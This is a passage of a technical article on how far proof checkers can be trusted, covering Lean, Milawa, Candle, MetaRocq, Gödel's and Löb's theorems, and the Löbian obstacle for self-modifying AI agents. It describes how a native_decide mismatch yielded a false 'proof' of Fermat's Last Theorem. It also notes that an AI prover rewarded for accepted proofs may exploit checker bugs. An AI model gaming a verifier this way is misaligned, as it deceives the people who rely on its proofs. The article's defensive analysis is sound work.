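This makes GMP part of the trusted computing base, since the kernel accepts answers that it has not worked out from the definitions. Lean began requiring GMP 6.3.0 or newer in version 4.34.0, because bugs in earlier GMP versions could produce unsound results in rare cases (Lean, 2026). People who build Lean themselves can choose Lean's own arithmetic code instead. The same release limits each number that the kernel computes to 128 MB by default. Without a limit, a very short proof could make the kernel compute a number that fills many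 gigabytes.

Developers can sometimes make evaluation faster without adding trusted code. In the same release, they rewrote Lean's definitions of "and", "or" and "not" using a more basic construction that the kernel evaluates much faster. The compiler does not support that construction, so they made it use the old definitions. Compiled programs stay the same, but the kernel and the compiler now start from different definitions of "and". A proved equation connects these two definitions, but for some other functions only the programmers' care ensures that the two versions agree.

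### Running compiled code

A kernel that evaluates functions step by step is much slower than compiled machine code. Lean's "native_decide" tactic compiles the test and runs it. If the test returns true, the tactic adds an axiom that records the answer, and the kernel never repeats the calculation. Rocq's "native_compute" translates expressions into OCaml and compiles them.

Iskander and Kirah use native_decide for one small result about a random number generator that produces 12-bit numbers, from 0 to 4,095. When these are reduced modulo 3,329, the remainder 0 comes up twice as often as 767. They note that decide could check the same fact inside the kernel, though more slowly. Yet the caption of their summary table describes all the theorems as kernel-verified, which is wrong for this one. The error matters little here, but it shows how easily a reader can be misled about what a result depends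 on.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed what trusting compiled code can cost. Trail of Bits is a security company whose researchers were trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. They found a fault in String.Pos.Raw.extract, a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string. The kernel uses the function's logical definition, while compiled programs use native code. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the logical definition returns the empty string, but the native code returned the entire original string. A short "proof" exploits the difference:

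1. The ordinary evaluator shows that the piece is the empty string.
2. The native code returns the whole string for the same piece, and native_decide records this as an axiom.
3. The empty string therefore equals a string that is not empty. This is a contradiction, so every statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but the same method would have proved its negation just as easily, and Lean's editor displayed its usual blue check marks.

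Printing the proof's axioms, as Lean's developers advise, was enough to show that it relied on more than Lean's three standard axioms. The list includes a fourth with "native_decide" in its name. The kernel was right to accept the derivation, because a contradiction does follow from that axiom, and Trail of Bits stress that they did not find a kernel flaw.

The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch within five days. A quick repair helps only with the functions somebody has examined. A proof that uses native_decide depends on the compiler and the native version of every function the test calls, and a dishonest prover needs only one mismatch among them.

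### Milawa's ladder of checkers

Milawa also runs compiled code to check proofs, but it first requires a proof about what that code accepts. Its logic describes functions on natural numbers, symbols and ordered pairs, and almost every such function is also a program in the language Lisp. Proofs are built from ordered pairs, so the proof checker can be a function in the logic, and Milawa can prove theorems about it.

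The kernel has 1,700 lines of Lisp. About 800 of them define the original checker, which accepts only primitive steps such as Cut. The rest handles commands to prove theorems, define functions and switch to a new checker. Before it carries out a switch, the kernel requires a theorem that Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim. If C₁ is the original checker and C is the new one, the claim is roughly:

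> for every x, if C accepts x, then there is some p that C₁ accepts and that has the same conclusion as x.

A checker that lets users swap the sides of an "or" in one step would qualify, because the three-line derivation above can replace every such step. For each new kind of step, the user proves that a function called a builder turns primitive proofs of the premises into a primitive proof of the conclusion. Users can prove this in Milawa because its builders are functions in its own logic. HOL Light's derived rules are OCaml programs outside its logic, so users cannot prove theorems about them directly in HOL Light.

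Jared Davis wanted to install a complete theorem prover in the style of ACL2, an established system for verifying hardware and software. According to his thesis, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, he planned the fidelity proof in ACL2 and then repeated it with Milawa's own tactics. He needed to trust neither, because the tactics wrote out their proofs for a checker to verify. But the full proof in primitive steps was far too large for his computers, so he divided the work into levels, each verifying the next. A new level has to shorten later proofs substantially and still be simple enough for the level below to verify.

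The table lists the levels and, for one example, the size of the proof and the time needed to check it. The example is a lemma that whenever Milawa's evaluator calculates, say, that the factorial of 5 is 120, a primitive proof of that equation exists. Sizes are in millions of ordered pairs, Lisp's basic unit of storage.

| Level | What the checker newly accepts as a step | Proof size | Checking time (seconds) |
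| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Primitive rules only | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | 26 derived rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals as lists of alternatives | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Reasoning from assumed equalities | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | The core method for splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
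| 7 | The full case-splitting tactic | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Detailed records of rewriting, which replaces expressions with equal ones | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional rules, without a record | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditional rules, without a record | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining tactics, in any sequence | 27 | 163 |

The attempt at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. Between Levels 2 and 11, the proof shrinks by a factor of about 300, and checking time falls from almost nine hours to less than three minutes. A higher level does not always make a proof smaller. For another lemma in *A self-verifying theorem prover*, the proof grew from 36 to 76 million pairs between Levels 7 and 8, although checking time fell from 332 seconds to 50. Overall, that lemma's proof shrank from 3,681 million pairs at Level 1 to 0.8 million at Level 11.

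Only the fidelity claim for Level 2 needed a proof in primitive steps. Together with the libraries it uses, that proof contains 4,188 theorems and takes 1.7 GB on disk. The whole ladder has 13,563 theorems and takes 8.4 GB. Level 10 accounts for almost half of all the ordered pairs, and one lemma about the rewriting program needs 19.6 billion.

### From a higher-level proof to a primitive one

When Level 11 accepts a statement, the system does not need to generate the primitive proof because, as Moore notes in *Milawa*, Davis proved that one exists. Milawa's logic has no symbol for "there exists", so the fidelity claim uses a witness function. The logic assumes only that this function returns a proof of a statement whenever one exists. It gives no method for computing the proof, and Milawa stops with an error if a program tries to run the function.

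The argument for trusting Level 11 starts with Level 2's fidelity claim, which has a primitive proof that C₁ has checked. If the claim is true, everything that Level 2 accepts has a primitive proof. Level 2 accepted the fidelity claim for Level 3, so that claim has a primitive proof too, even though nobody has written it down. The same reasoning applies at each level up to Level 11.

This argument requires the user to assume that whenever Milawa's logic proves that some finite object passes a test, such an object exists. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. For example, if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "arithmetic proves a contradiction". The enlarged theory proves that a derivation of a contradiction exists in arithmetic, but there is none. If Milawa's logic had a defect of this kind, it might prove the fidelity claim for a checker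 that accepts statements with no primitive proof.

That assumption is enough to show that the statements Level 11 accepts are provable at Level 1. To conclude that they are true, the user must also assume that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth. Davis argued informally for both assumptions in his thesis, and Davis and Myreen later proved them in HOL4.

The fidelity claim only compares two checkers, so Milawa never has to prove that everything provable in its logic is true, which Löb's theorem would prevent it from doing if its logic is consistent. Level 11 finds the proofs, but lower levels check them, so Level 11 doesn't have to verify itself. *A self-verifying theorem prover* compares having a prover verify itself to asking someone, "Do you ever lie?"

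### The runtime beneath the ladder

A fidelity claim is about a function in the logic, but the computer runs a compiled Lisp program. If the two disagreed, as Lean's two versions of the string function did, the claim would provide no assurance about the compiled checker. Milawa's kernel reduces this risk by passing each ordinary function's logical definition to the Lisp system and preventing users from redefining the function. The Lisp system can still have bugs, and it is much bigger than the kernel. According to Davis and Myreen, the source code of a Common Lisp or OCaml system is typically 15 to 50 MB.

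Jitawa is a small Lisp system designed to run Milawa. It includes a parser, a garbage collector that reclaims unused memory, and a compiler that translates functions into machine code as users define them. A HOL4 proof shows that Jitawa's 8,200 machine instructions implement Lisp correctly on a mathematical model of the processor. An unverified program, consisting mainly of about 200 lines of C, allocates memory and starts the verified code. Checking the entire ladder on Jitawa takes five days, about eight times as long as on Clozure Common Lisp, a mature but unverified system.

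Davis and Myreen also verified the kernel and combined the results into one theorem: for any input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error or prints only statements that are true in the intended interpretation of Milawa's logic. The theorem still depends on HOL4, the processor model, the operating system and hardware, and the definitions that express what "true" means.

A verified runtime made it safe to add a command much like native_decide, the feature that failed in Lean. The command runs a function from the logic on given values, using compiled code, and records the result as a theorem. Unlike with native_decide, a proof shows that the compiled code agrees with the logical definition.

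Building and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years, and Milawa's simple logic and programming language helped. Davis and Myreen expected a similar project to be considerably harder for a mainstream prover. ACL2 has a larger kernel and closer ties to its Lisp system, while HOL4 and HOL Light have more powerful logics and need more elaborate runtimes.

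## Can a proof checker be proved sound?

A proof can show that a checker follows its rules, even when the proof uses the system that the checker serves. But a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove that its own rules never lead to a contradiction. Soundness proofs for proof assistants therefore either show only that the program follows the rules or rely on assumptions beyond those rules. For example, Davis and Myreen verified Milawa in HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's.

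### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931. They apply to any theory T that contains enough arithmetic to reason about finite computations and whose axioms a program can list. Since a formal proof is a finite string of symbols, a number can encode it. The claim "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from T's axioms" is then a statement of arithmetic, which logicians write as Con(T). Gödel's second theorem is:

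> If T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

The argument uses a statement G that T can prove equivalent to "T does not prove G". Suppose T proves G. That proof is finite, and T can verify it line by line, so T also proves "T proves G". But T also proves "T does not prove G", because it proves G and the equivalence. These two conclusions contradict each other, so a consistent T does not prove G.

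This reasoning concerns finite strings, so T can reproduce it and prove "if Con(T), then T does not prove G", which is equivalent to "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

If a checker provably accepts every valid proof in T, then a proof inside T that the checker never accepts 0 = 1 would give a proof of Con(T) in T, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T would be inconsistent. Even without Gödel's theorem, such a proof would be poor evidence for the logic, because an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency.

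The theorem leaves several useful results open:

- T can prove that a checker is sound for T, in the sense that whenever it accepts a certificate for s, T proves s. This does not imply that T is consistent, because every checker is sound for an inconsistent theory.
- A stronger theory can prove Con(T).
- T can prove the consistency of a weaker theory, such as T without one of its axioms.

### When consistency is enough

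Many theorems have the form "every number passes this mechanical test". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, is an example, because a program can test any particular number by trying all the pairs. Logicians call these Π1 statements. A theory can be consistent and still prove false statements of other kinds, but not of this kind:

> If T is consistent and can carry out finite computations, every Π1 statement that T proves is true.

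To see why, suppose that T proves "every number passes the test" and that some number k fails it. Running the test on k is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce each step, so T proves "k fails". T also proves "k passes", as a special case of the general statement, so T is inconsistent. The argument works even if k is so large that no computer could test it.

The Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the primes, has an equivalent of this form. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it holds exactly when every whole number n above 1 satisfies

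> σ(n) < H + e^H · ln(H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

and σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the bound is about 28.32. A program could detect any violation by calculating enough decimal places. So if a theory proves the Riemann Hypothesis and Lagarias's equivalence, its consistency is enough to guarantee that the hypothesis is true.

"This program never divides by zero" is a Π1 statement, because a program can check the first n steps for any n and any input. "This program eventually stops" is not Π1, and a consistent theory could prove it about a program that actually runs forever, just as a consistent theory can prove the false claim that arithmetic contains a contradiction.

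Some claims about checkers are also Π1, such as "This checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1", since a program can run the checker on any given certificate. If a consistent system proves this claim, the claim is true, even if the system also proves falsehoods of other kinds. "Whenever this checker accepts a certificate, some derivation exists" is not in Π1 form, which is why Milawa's users have to assume more than consistency. A soundness proof can avoid this problem by including a program, with a known limit on its running time, that converts each accepted certificate into a derivation, and by showing that the program's output is always valid.

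### From HOL Light to Candle

The usual way to prove a logic consistent is to build a model, which gives every expression a meaning. In a model of higher-order logic, each type becomes a set and each expression a member of one of those sets. One then shows that the axioms are true in the model and that each rule derives only true statements from true ones. Since 0 = 1 is false in the model, it cannot be derived.

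Attempting this kind of proof can also reveal missing conditions. If HOL Light's rule ABS lacked its check on the assumptions, nobody could prove that it preserves truth, because it could derive a false statement from a true one.

In 2006, Harrison built such models inside HOL Light. The difficulty is making a model large enough to contain the sets that represent all the types. Without the axiom of infinity, every type can be finite, since the type of truth values has two members and there are nᵐ functions from a type with m members to a type with n members. Full HOL has plenty of room for these finite sets.

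With the axiom of infinity, the types include the numbers, the sets of numbers, the sets of those sets, and so on, each larger than the one before. No single type that HOL can construct is big enough to hold them all. Harrison therefore added an axiom, I, that provides a bigger type. It is larger than HOL's basic infinite type, and if a collection is smaller than the new type, then so is the collection of all its subsets. He obtained two theorems:

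> HOL proves Con(HOL without infinity).
>
> HOL + I proves Con(HOL).

Most mathematicians would find Axiom I easy to accept, since standard set theory proves that a collection of this size exists. The theorem about HOL without infinity needs no new axiom. It already covers much of what people worry about in a kernel, because mistakes in renaming variables, which caused almost all the implementation bugs that Harrison described, have nothing to do with infinity.

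Harrison left out the rules for defining new constants and types. This was a significant gap, because the contradiction in early versions of HOL came from a definition. He also wrote the formal description of the kernel's OCaml code by hand, so the proof did not show that the code behaves as described.

Kumar, Arthan, Myreen and Owens filled both gaps in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016). They proved in HOL4 that the inference rules, including those for definitions, are sound. They made the existence of a universe of sets with certain properties a hypothesis of the theorem, rather than adding an axiom as Harrison did, so a reader can see exactly what the result depends on. They also produced an implementation of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that the implementation follows the rules.

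Candle, which Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, extends this kernel to a complete proof assistant. It is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, and users enter commands and write tactics much as they would in HOL Light. Its main theorem, also proved in HOL4, is that every theorem the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The guarantee covers any program users enter, so it also addresses Adams's worry that hostile code might tamper with a theorem after it is proved.

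Verifying a proof checker down to machine code removes several layers from the trusted computing base. CakeML's compilation route has verified memory management and its own verified library for large-number arithmetic, for which Lean's kernel normally relies on GMP. The remaining trusted base resembles that of cake_lpr, CakeML's checker for SAT certificates, but also includes the formal definition of a valid statement.

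A soundness proof can also make it safer to enlarge a kernel. In 2023, Abrahamsson and Myreen gave Candle's kernel an evaluator, which HOL Light lacks, and extended the soundness proof to cover it. The evaluator made some calculations several orders of magnitude faster.

### MetaRocq and the assumption that evaluation ends

A similar proof for Rocq is harder because its kernel decides whether two expressions are equal by evaluating them. The checker always gives an answer only if evaluation always ends, and Rocq cannot prove that it does.

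If evaluation in Rocq always ends, then Rocq is consistent. A proof of False in Rocq is an expression of type False. Fully evaluating it would have to produce one of the basic forms from which Rocq builds the members of that type, and False has none. So if every well-typed expression evaluates to a final form, no proof of False exists without extra axioms. A proof inside Rocq that evaluation always ends would therefore yield a proof inside Rocq of Rocq's own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof if Rocq is consistent.

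MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, formalises Rocq inside Rocq. Its developers assume as an axiom that evaluation ends. In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2025), Sozeau, Forster and colleagues present a checker and prove that it accepts everything that is valid under a formal specification of Rocq's rules, and nothing else. The checker omits some features of the real kernel, including the module system and the rule that identifies a function f with λx. f(x).

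Sozeau and colleagues describe the result as replacing a trusted code base with a "trusted theory base". The replacement is worthwhile because, by their count, people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq's kernel, while the underlying theory had stayed stable. But the specification is long, and a mistake in it would carry over into the verified checker. For example, if a rule's specification omitted a necessary condition, the checker would accept invalid proofs. Proving that the program matches the specification would not reveal the omission, but a model would, because the rule would no longer preserve truth.

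### Lean4Lean

Another problem is that no program can decide every question of equality in Lean's theory, as Carneiro showed in earlier work. Lean's kernel therefore recognises only some of the equalities that the theory allows. It can accept a = b and b = c and still reject a = c. Tests in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, appear to show this. The official kernel accepts both steps of one such chain but rejects the equality between its two ends. The arena sets no expected answer for such cases, because nobody knows of a way they affect soundness.

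Carneiro's Lean4Lean consists of a proof checker written in Lean and a formal account of Lean's theory for verifying the checker. The checker can handle all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Carneiro has proved parts of the checker correct, and the work led him to find and fix a soundness bug.

The formal proof of Lean's consistency is unfinished. Carneiro's proof for Lean 3 was on paper and interpreted Lean's types as sets. According to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, the abstract of a January 2026 talk, nobody had yet formalised the corresponding soundness proof, and logicians did not completely understand the properties of Lean's theory.

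In tests reported in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted 143 of 150 valid ones. One of the seven it wrongly rejected was a 1.5-gigabyte library named navier-stokes-euler. Rejecting valid proofs inconveniences users but does not make a checker unsound.

### How strong is Lean's theory?

Any proof that Lean is consistent must use a theory that goes beyond Lean's own. Carneiro's pen-and-paper proof used standard set theory (ZFC) plus an axiom for each number n that at least n "inaccessible cardinals" exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The proof uses them because Lean has an infinite sequence of universes, which are types whose members are types, and each universe is a member of the next.

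Logicians have also shown that if Lean is consistent, so is this extended set theory. But even when two theories are consistent under the same conditions, one can prove false statements that the other doesn't. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is added. A mathematician who trusts set theory therefore needs more than these consistency results to trust Lean's theorems.

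*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) makes a closer comparison for statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. The language of these statements, second-order arithmetic, can express much of ordinary mathematics. The paper shows that Lean proves such a statement exactly when set theory with the inaccessible cardinals does. Anyone who accepts that set theory therefore has the same reason to believe Lean's theorems of this kind, provided that the checker is sound.

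Lean can prove the consistency of parts of its own theory, much as HOL can. For any fixed n, it can use higher universes to build a model of Lean restricted to n universes. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because Lean cannot combine these results into a single theorem covering every n. A proof of False is finite and uses only finitely many universes, so the combined theorem would prove Lean's own consistency.

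### What is known about con-leche and con-ron?

In November 2026, two organisations behind Lean and its library, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mint (2026) reported that they named con-leche and con-ron among the checkers used and said that both have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Mint added that this addressed concerns about flaws in Lean's underlying logic.

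Mint's report does not specify the exact theorems, the system used to prove them, the assumptions, or whether people or AI systems wrote the proofs. These details matter because "cannot accept an incorrect proof" could refer to two very different results.

One kind of soundness proof would show that everything a checker accepts follows from Lean's rules. Lean could prove this without extra assumptions. Such a proof would protect users from programming errors in the checker but would provide no evidence that Lean's rules are consistent.

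The other possible result is that the checker never accepts a proof of False. Proving this would address concerns about the logic. But without an extra assumption, a consistent Lean cannot prove it for a checker that can handle every Lean proof. The proof would need an axiom like Harrison's, a limit on the number of universes, or a stronger system.

The arena's figures show that the checkers are practical to use, though they do not reveal which result their authors proved:

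| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs accepted / rejected / declined | Time to check Mathlib |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 17.0 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 9.6 minutes |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 minutes |
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 minutes |

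A checker "declines" a test when it doesn't support a feature the test uses, runs out of time or crashes. The checkers con-leche and con-ron declined the same nine tests, including a large library called cedar. Restricting what a checker accepts can make its soundness easier to prove, but Gödel's theorem still applies if users can rewrite every Lean proof in the form the checker supports.

Because con-leche is a Lean program, a Lean proof can refer directly to its definition. Anyone who runs it must still trust the compiler that turns that definition into machine code. con-ron is written in Rust, so a proof about it needs a formal account of what the Rust code does. The Rust compiler must also be trusted unless the proof extends to machine code.

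### Is it circular to verify a checker with a proof assistant?

The sceptic objects that a soundness proof needs a checker too, and that a faulty checker might accept a false soundness theorem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises a similar worry about one computer checking another's work. It answers that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. This is a good answer for programming errors, but not for flaws in the logic, because every version implements the same logic.

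How much a soundness proof adds depends on where the fault lies and which system checks the proof.

| Possible fault | Verified in the system it checks | Verified in a different system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new checker's code breaks a rule | An honest proof attempt gets stuck | An honest proof attempt gets stuck |
| The kernel that checks the soundness proof has a bug | A proof could exploit it, and the new checker may share it | A proof could exploit it, but the new checker is less likely to share it |
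| The logic is contradictory | The soundness theorem may still go through | The other system cannot prove the logic consistent unless it is inconsistent too |

The first row shows why verification inside the same system is worth the effort, and the soundness bug that Carneiro found is a practical example. A soundness proof has to cover every case in the code, including those that no ordinary certificate would reach, so a missing condition leaves a gap in the proof. A faulty kernel would accept the proof despite the gap only if the proof happened to use the fault.

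An honest human author is very unlikely to write a false soundness proof that happens to exploit a bug in the checker. An AI prover is more likely to do so if its training rewards accepted proofs. Its soundness proof therefore needs the same precautions as any other untrusted proof, including checks by independent programs.

The arena's test suite contains a 669-megabyte export named con-leche, which appears to be the Lean code and proofs of the checker con-leche. The checker accepts this export in about a minute and a half. If the export includes the soundness proof, con-leche has accepted a proof of its own soundness. That alone would be weak evidence, since a program that accepted everything would accept it too. But the official kernel, Lean4Lean and most of the other entries in the arena also accept the export. A false soundness proof could get past all of them only by exploiting a fault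 that they share.

A different system can help with doubts about Lean's logic itself, and it needs only to be consistent. Con(T), the statement that a theory T is consistent, is a Π1 statement, so if a consistent system proves Con(T), then T is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* discusses a project of this kind, which would formalise Carneiro's set-theoretic model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory. The project would produce a Lean kernel verified outside Lean, and could also lead to a tool that turns Lean proofs into set-theoretic proofs for other programs to check. Bresolin and Mamino consider the work far from trivial.

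A proof in another system that Lean is consistent cannot remove all doubt, because that system has to assume something that Lean cannot prove. The other system's consistency is therefore a logically stronger claim than Lean's. A proof in set theory is still useful because mathematicians have studied set theory for more than a century, and many who have never read Lean's typing rules already have a view on whether to believe set theory's axioms.

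## Can a system accept a successor because it has proved the successor sound?

A system can accept a successor on the basis of a proof, but if both reason in the same consistent theory, the old system cannot prove that everything the new one proves is true. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a case where this matters, in which an operating system must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. Its designers could choose between two policies for treating the theorems a new version proves.

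- Rechecking. The old checker stays in place. Each time the new version wants to act on a statement φ, it submits its proof of φ, and the old checker verifies it.
- Advance acceptance. The old version proves, before the switch, that whatever the new version proves is true. The new version then takes over completely.

If the old checker rechecks the successor's proofs, the successor is another untrusted prover, and the old system doesn't need to prove anything about it. But the old checker must stay in use permanently, and it can only accept proofs short enough for it to process. Milawa's series of successively faster checkers loosens this limit on length without asserting that provable statements are true.

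Advance acceptance does need such an assertion. If the old version reasons in a theory T and the new one in T′, then T must prove the reflection principle for T′:

> for every statement φ: if T′ proves φ, then φ.

This is an infinite list of statements, one for each φ, because no formula in T's language can define truth for that whole language.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows where the reflection principle enters. Its agent, a program that chooses actions, has three parts. A fallback policy gives a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. A "suggester", which is clever but not fully trusted, proposes a different action along with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent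 takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. Anyone who believes T's theorems can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

Now suppose the suggested action is to install a successor of the same design, which checks proofs in T′. To approve it, the agent has to prove in T that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's own fallback policy. The argument has three steps:

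1. The successor's code shows that it will either take its default action or take an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
2. If it takes the default, there is nothing more to prove.
3. If it takes another action, the agent must get from "T′ proves that this action is at least as good" to "this action is at least as good".

Step 3 is an instance of the reflection principle for T′.

The agent could avoid step 3 by predicting exactly what the successor would do, but an agent that could predict a smarter successor's every action would already be as smart as the successor. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a system whose exact outputs one cannot predict. An article titled *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer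 Deep Blue. People could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to believe that they were chosen to win, because they understood how the computer searched through possible games. In the formal models, the corresponding rule is that a proof may mention the successor's actions only in general terms, as in "every action that the successor takes is safe". The principle sets a requirement for solutions but does not supply one.

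### Löb's theorem

The natural choice is to let T′ be T, since an agent should be able to move to faster hardware without changing its logic. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". The theorem relies on three facts about proofs, known as the derivability conditions:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. T can verify any finished proof line by line.
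2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
3. T proves □φ → □□φ. T can carry out the reasoning behind condition 1.

Any consistent theory with enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem satisfies them, given the usual definition of a proof. The theorem is:

> If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The derivation uses a statement ψ that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel's method for building self-referential statements produces such a ψ for any φ.

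| Line | What T proves | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Choice of ψ |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Condition 1 on line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Condition 2 on line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Condition 2 on the right-hand side of line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | Condition 3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The theorem's assumption |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ | Line 8 and the choice of ψ |
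| 10 | □ψ | Condition 1 on line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is "0 = 1", because □φ → φ is then equivalent to Con(T). For every φ, Löb's theorem implies that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T proves φ. So if a system and its successor both reason in T, the system can accept a statement from the successor in advance only if it could have confirmed that statement by rechecking.

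### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models AI systems that approve the construction of very similar systems, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. If every generation reasons in the same formal theory T and accepts in advance whatever the next one proves, T must prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") for every φ. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every φ, including 0 = 1, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

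Accepting fewer kinds of statement in advance does not remove the problem. Suppose T proves only that, for every action a, if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe. A proof that all actions are safe would give a proof for each one, so T also proves "if T proves that all actions are safe, then all actions are safe". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that all actions are safe, and the operating system would approve overwriting the file. Fallenstein and Soares point out the equivalent result for their agent, which would prove that every action is at least as good as the default, and therefore that the new fallback policy is the worst possible policy.

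Two different consistent theories, A and B, cannot prove each other sound either. If they did, B would prove "if A proves φ, then φ" for every φ. A could verify that proof and, since A accepts what B proves, would conclude the same statement. A would then have the reflection principle for itself and would be inconsistent.

Even an agent that never changes its code faces this obstacle, because its later self is also a successor whose decisions it has to evaluate. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* asks why an agent without trust in its later self should believe that its own continued existence is valuable. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys this difficulty along with others that face agents that are part of the world they reason about.

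Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent can fail if it simply assumes its successors are right. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or it can do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. If it does nothing now, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. Because the agent assumes that such a proof is right, it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases and that it may safely do nothing. It reaches the same conclusion at every later step and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox.

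An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory (ZFC) cannot complete this argument because it cannot prove that its later self's theorems are true, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake, so a method for getting around the obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

### Descending and ascending chains

The simplest way round gives each generation a weaker theory than the one before. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁. Version A of the operating system reasons in T₂, version B in T₁ and version C in T₀. Call a version safe if neither it nor any version that follows from it ever overwrites the file. A can prove in T₂ that B is safe:

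1. B's own code never writes to the file.
2. B installs a new version only after checking a proof in T₁ that the new version is safe.
3. T₂ includes the principle that if T₁ proves a version safe, it is safe.
4. So every version that B installs is safe, and therefore B is safe.

B can use the same argument in T₁ to prove that C is safe, with T₀ in place of T₁ in steps 2 and 3. C cannot use the argument for a further version that reasons in T₀, because T₀ does not prove its own reflection principle. C can still install a version whose safety has a direct proof in ZFC, such as one that cannot replace itself.

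Fallenstein and Soares start their example at T₇, which allows seven rewrites. All the theories in the sequence are consistent if ZFC plus one inaccessible cardinal is consistent, so believing in them requires no exotic assumption. A designer could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ but would still have to fix the number of rewrites in advance, and each rewrite uses up a level even if it only corrects a spelling mistake in the code.

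Alan Turing in 1939 and Solomon Feferman in 1962 studied the same kind of sequence in the opposite direction. As Fallenstein and Kumar describe these progressions, they start from a theory such as ordinary arithmetic and repeatedly add the reflection principles for the theories reached so far. After all the finite stages, the next theory combines them, and the process continues. Turing and Feferman showed that, in a technical sense, such progressions prove every true statement of arithmetic. But beyond the finite stages, different programs can list the axioms of what looks like the same stage, and finding one that leads to a proof of a particular truth can be as hard as settling that truth directly.

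A mathematician who believes T₀ has good reason to climb this ladder, because believing T₀ includes believing that its theorems are true. But a parent that reasons in T₀ cannot use the ladder to approve a child that reasons in T₁. T₁ proves Con(T₀), so if T₀ proved the reflection principle for T₁, it would prove its own consistency. A system that climbs therefore has to adopt each new reflection principle without a proof from its current theory, whereas every approval in the descending chain has a proof, although that chain eventually ends.

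### An endless chain for simple statements

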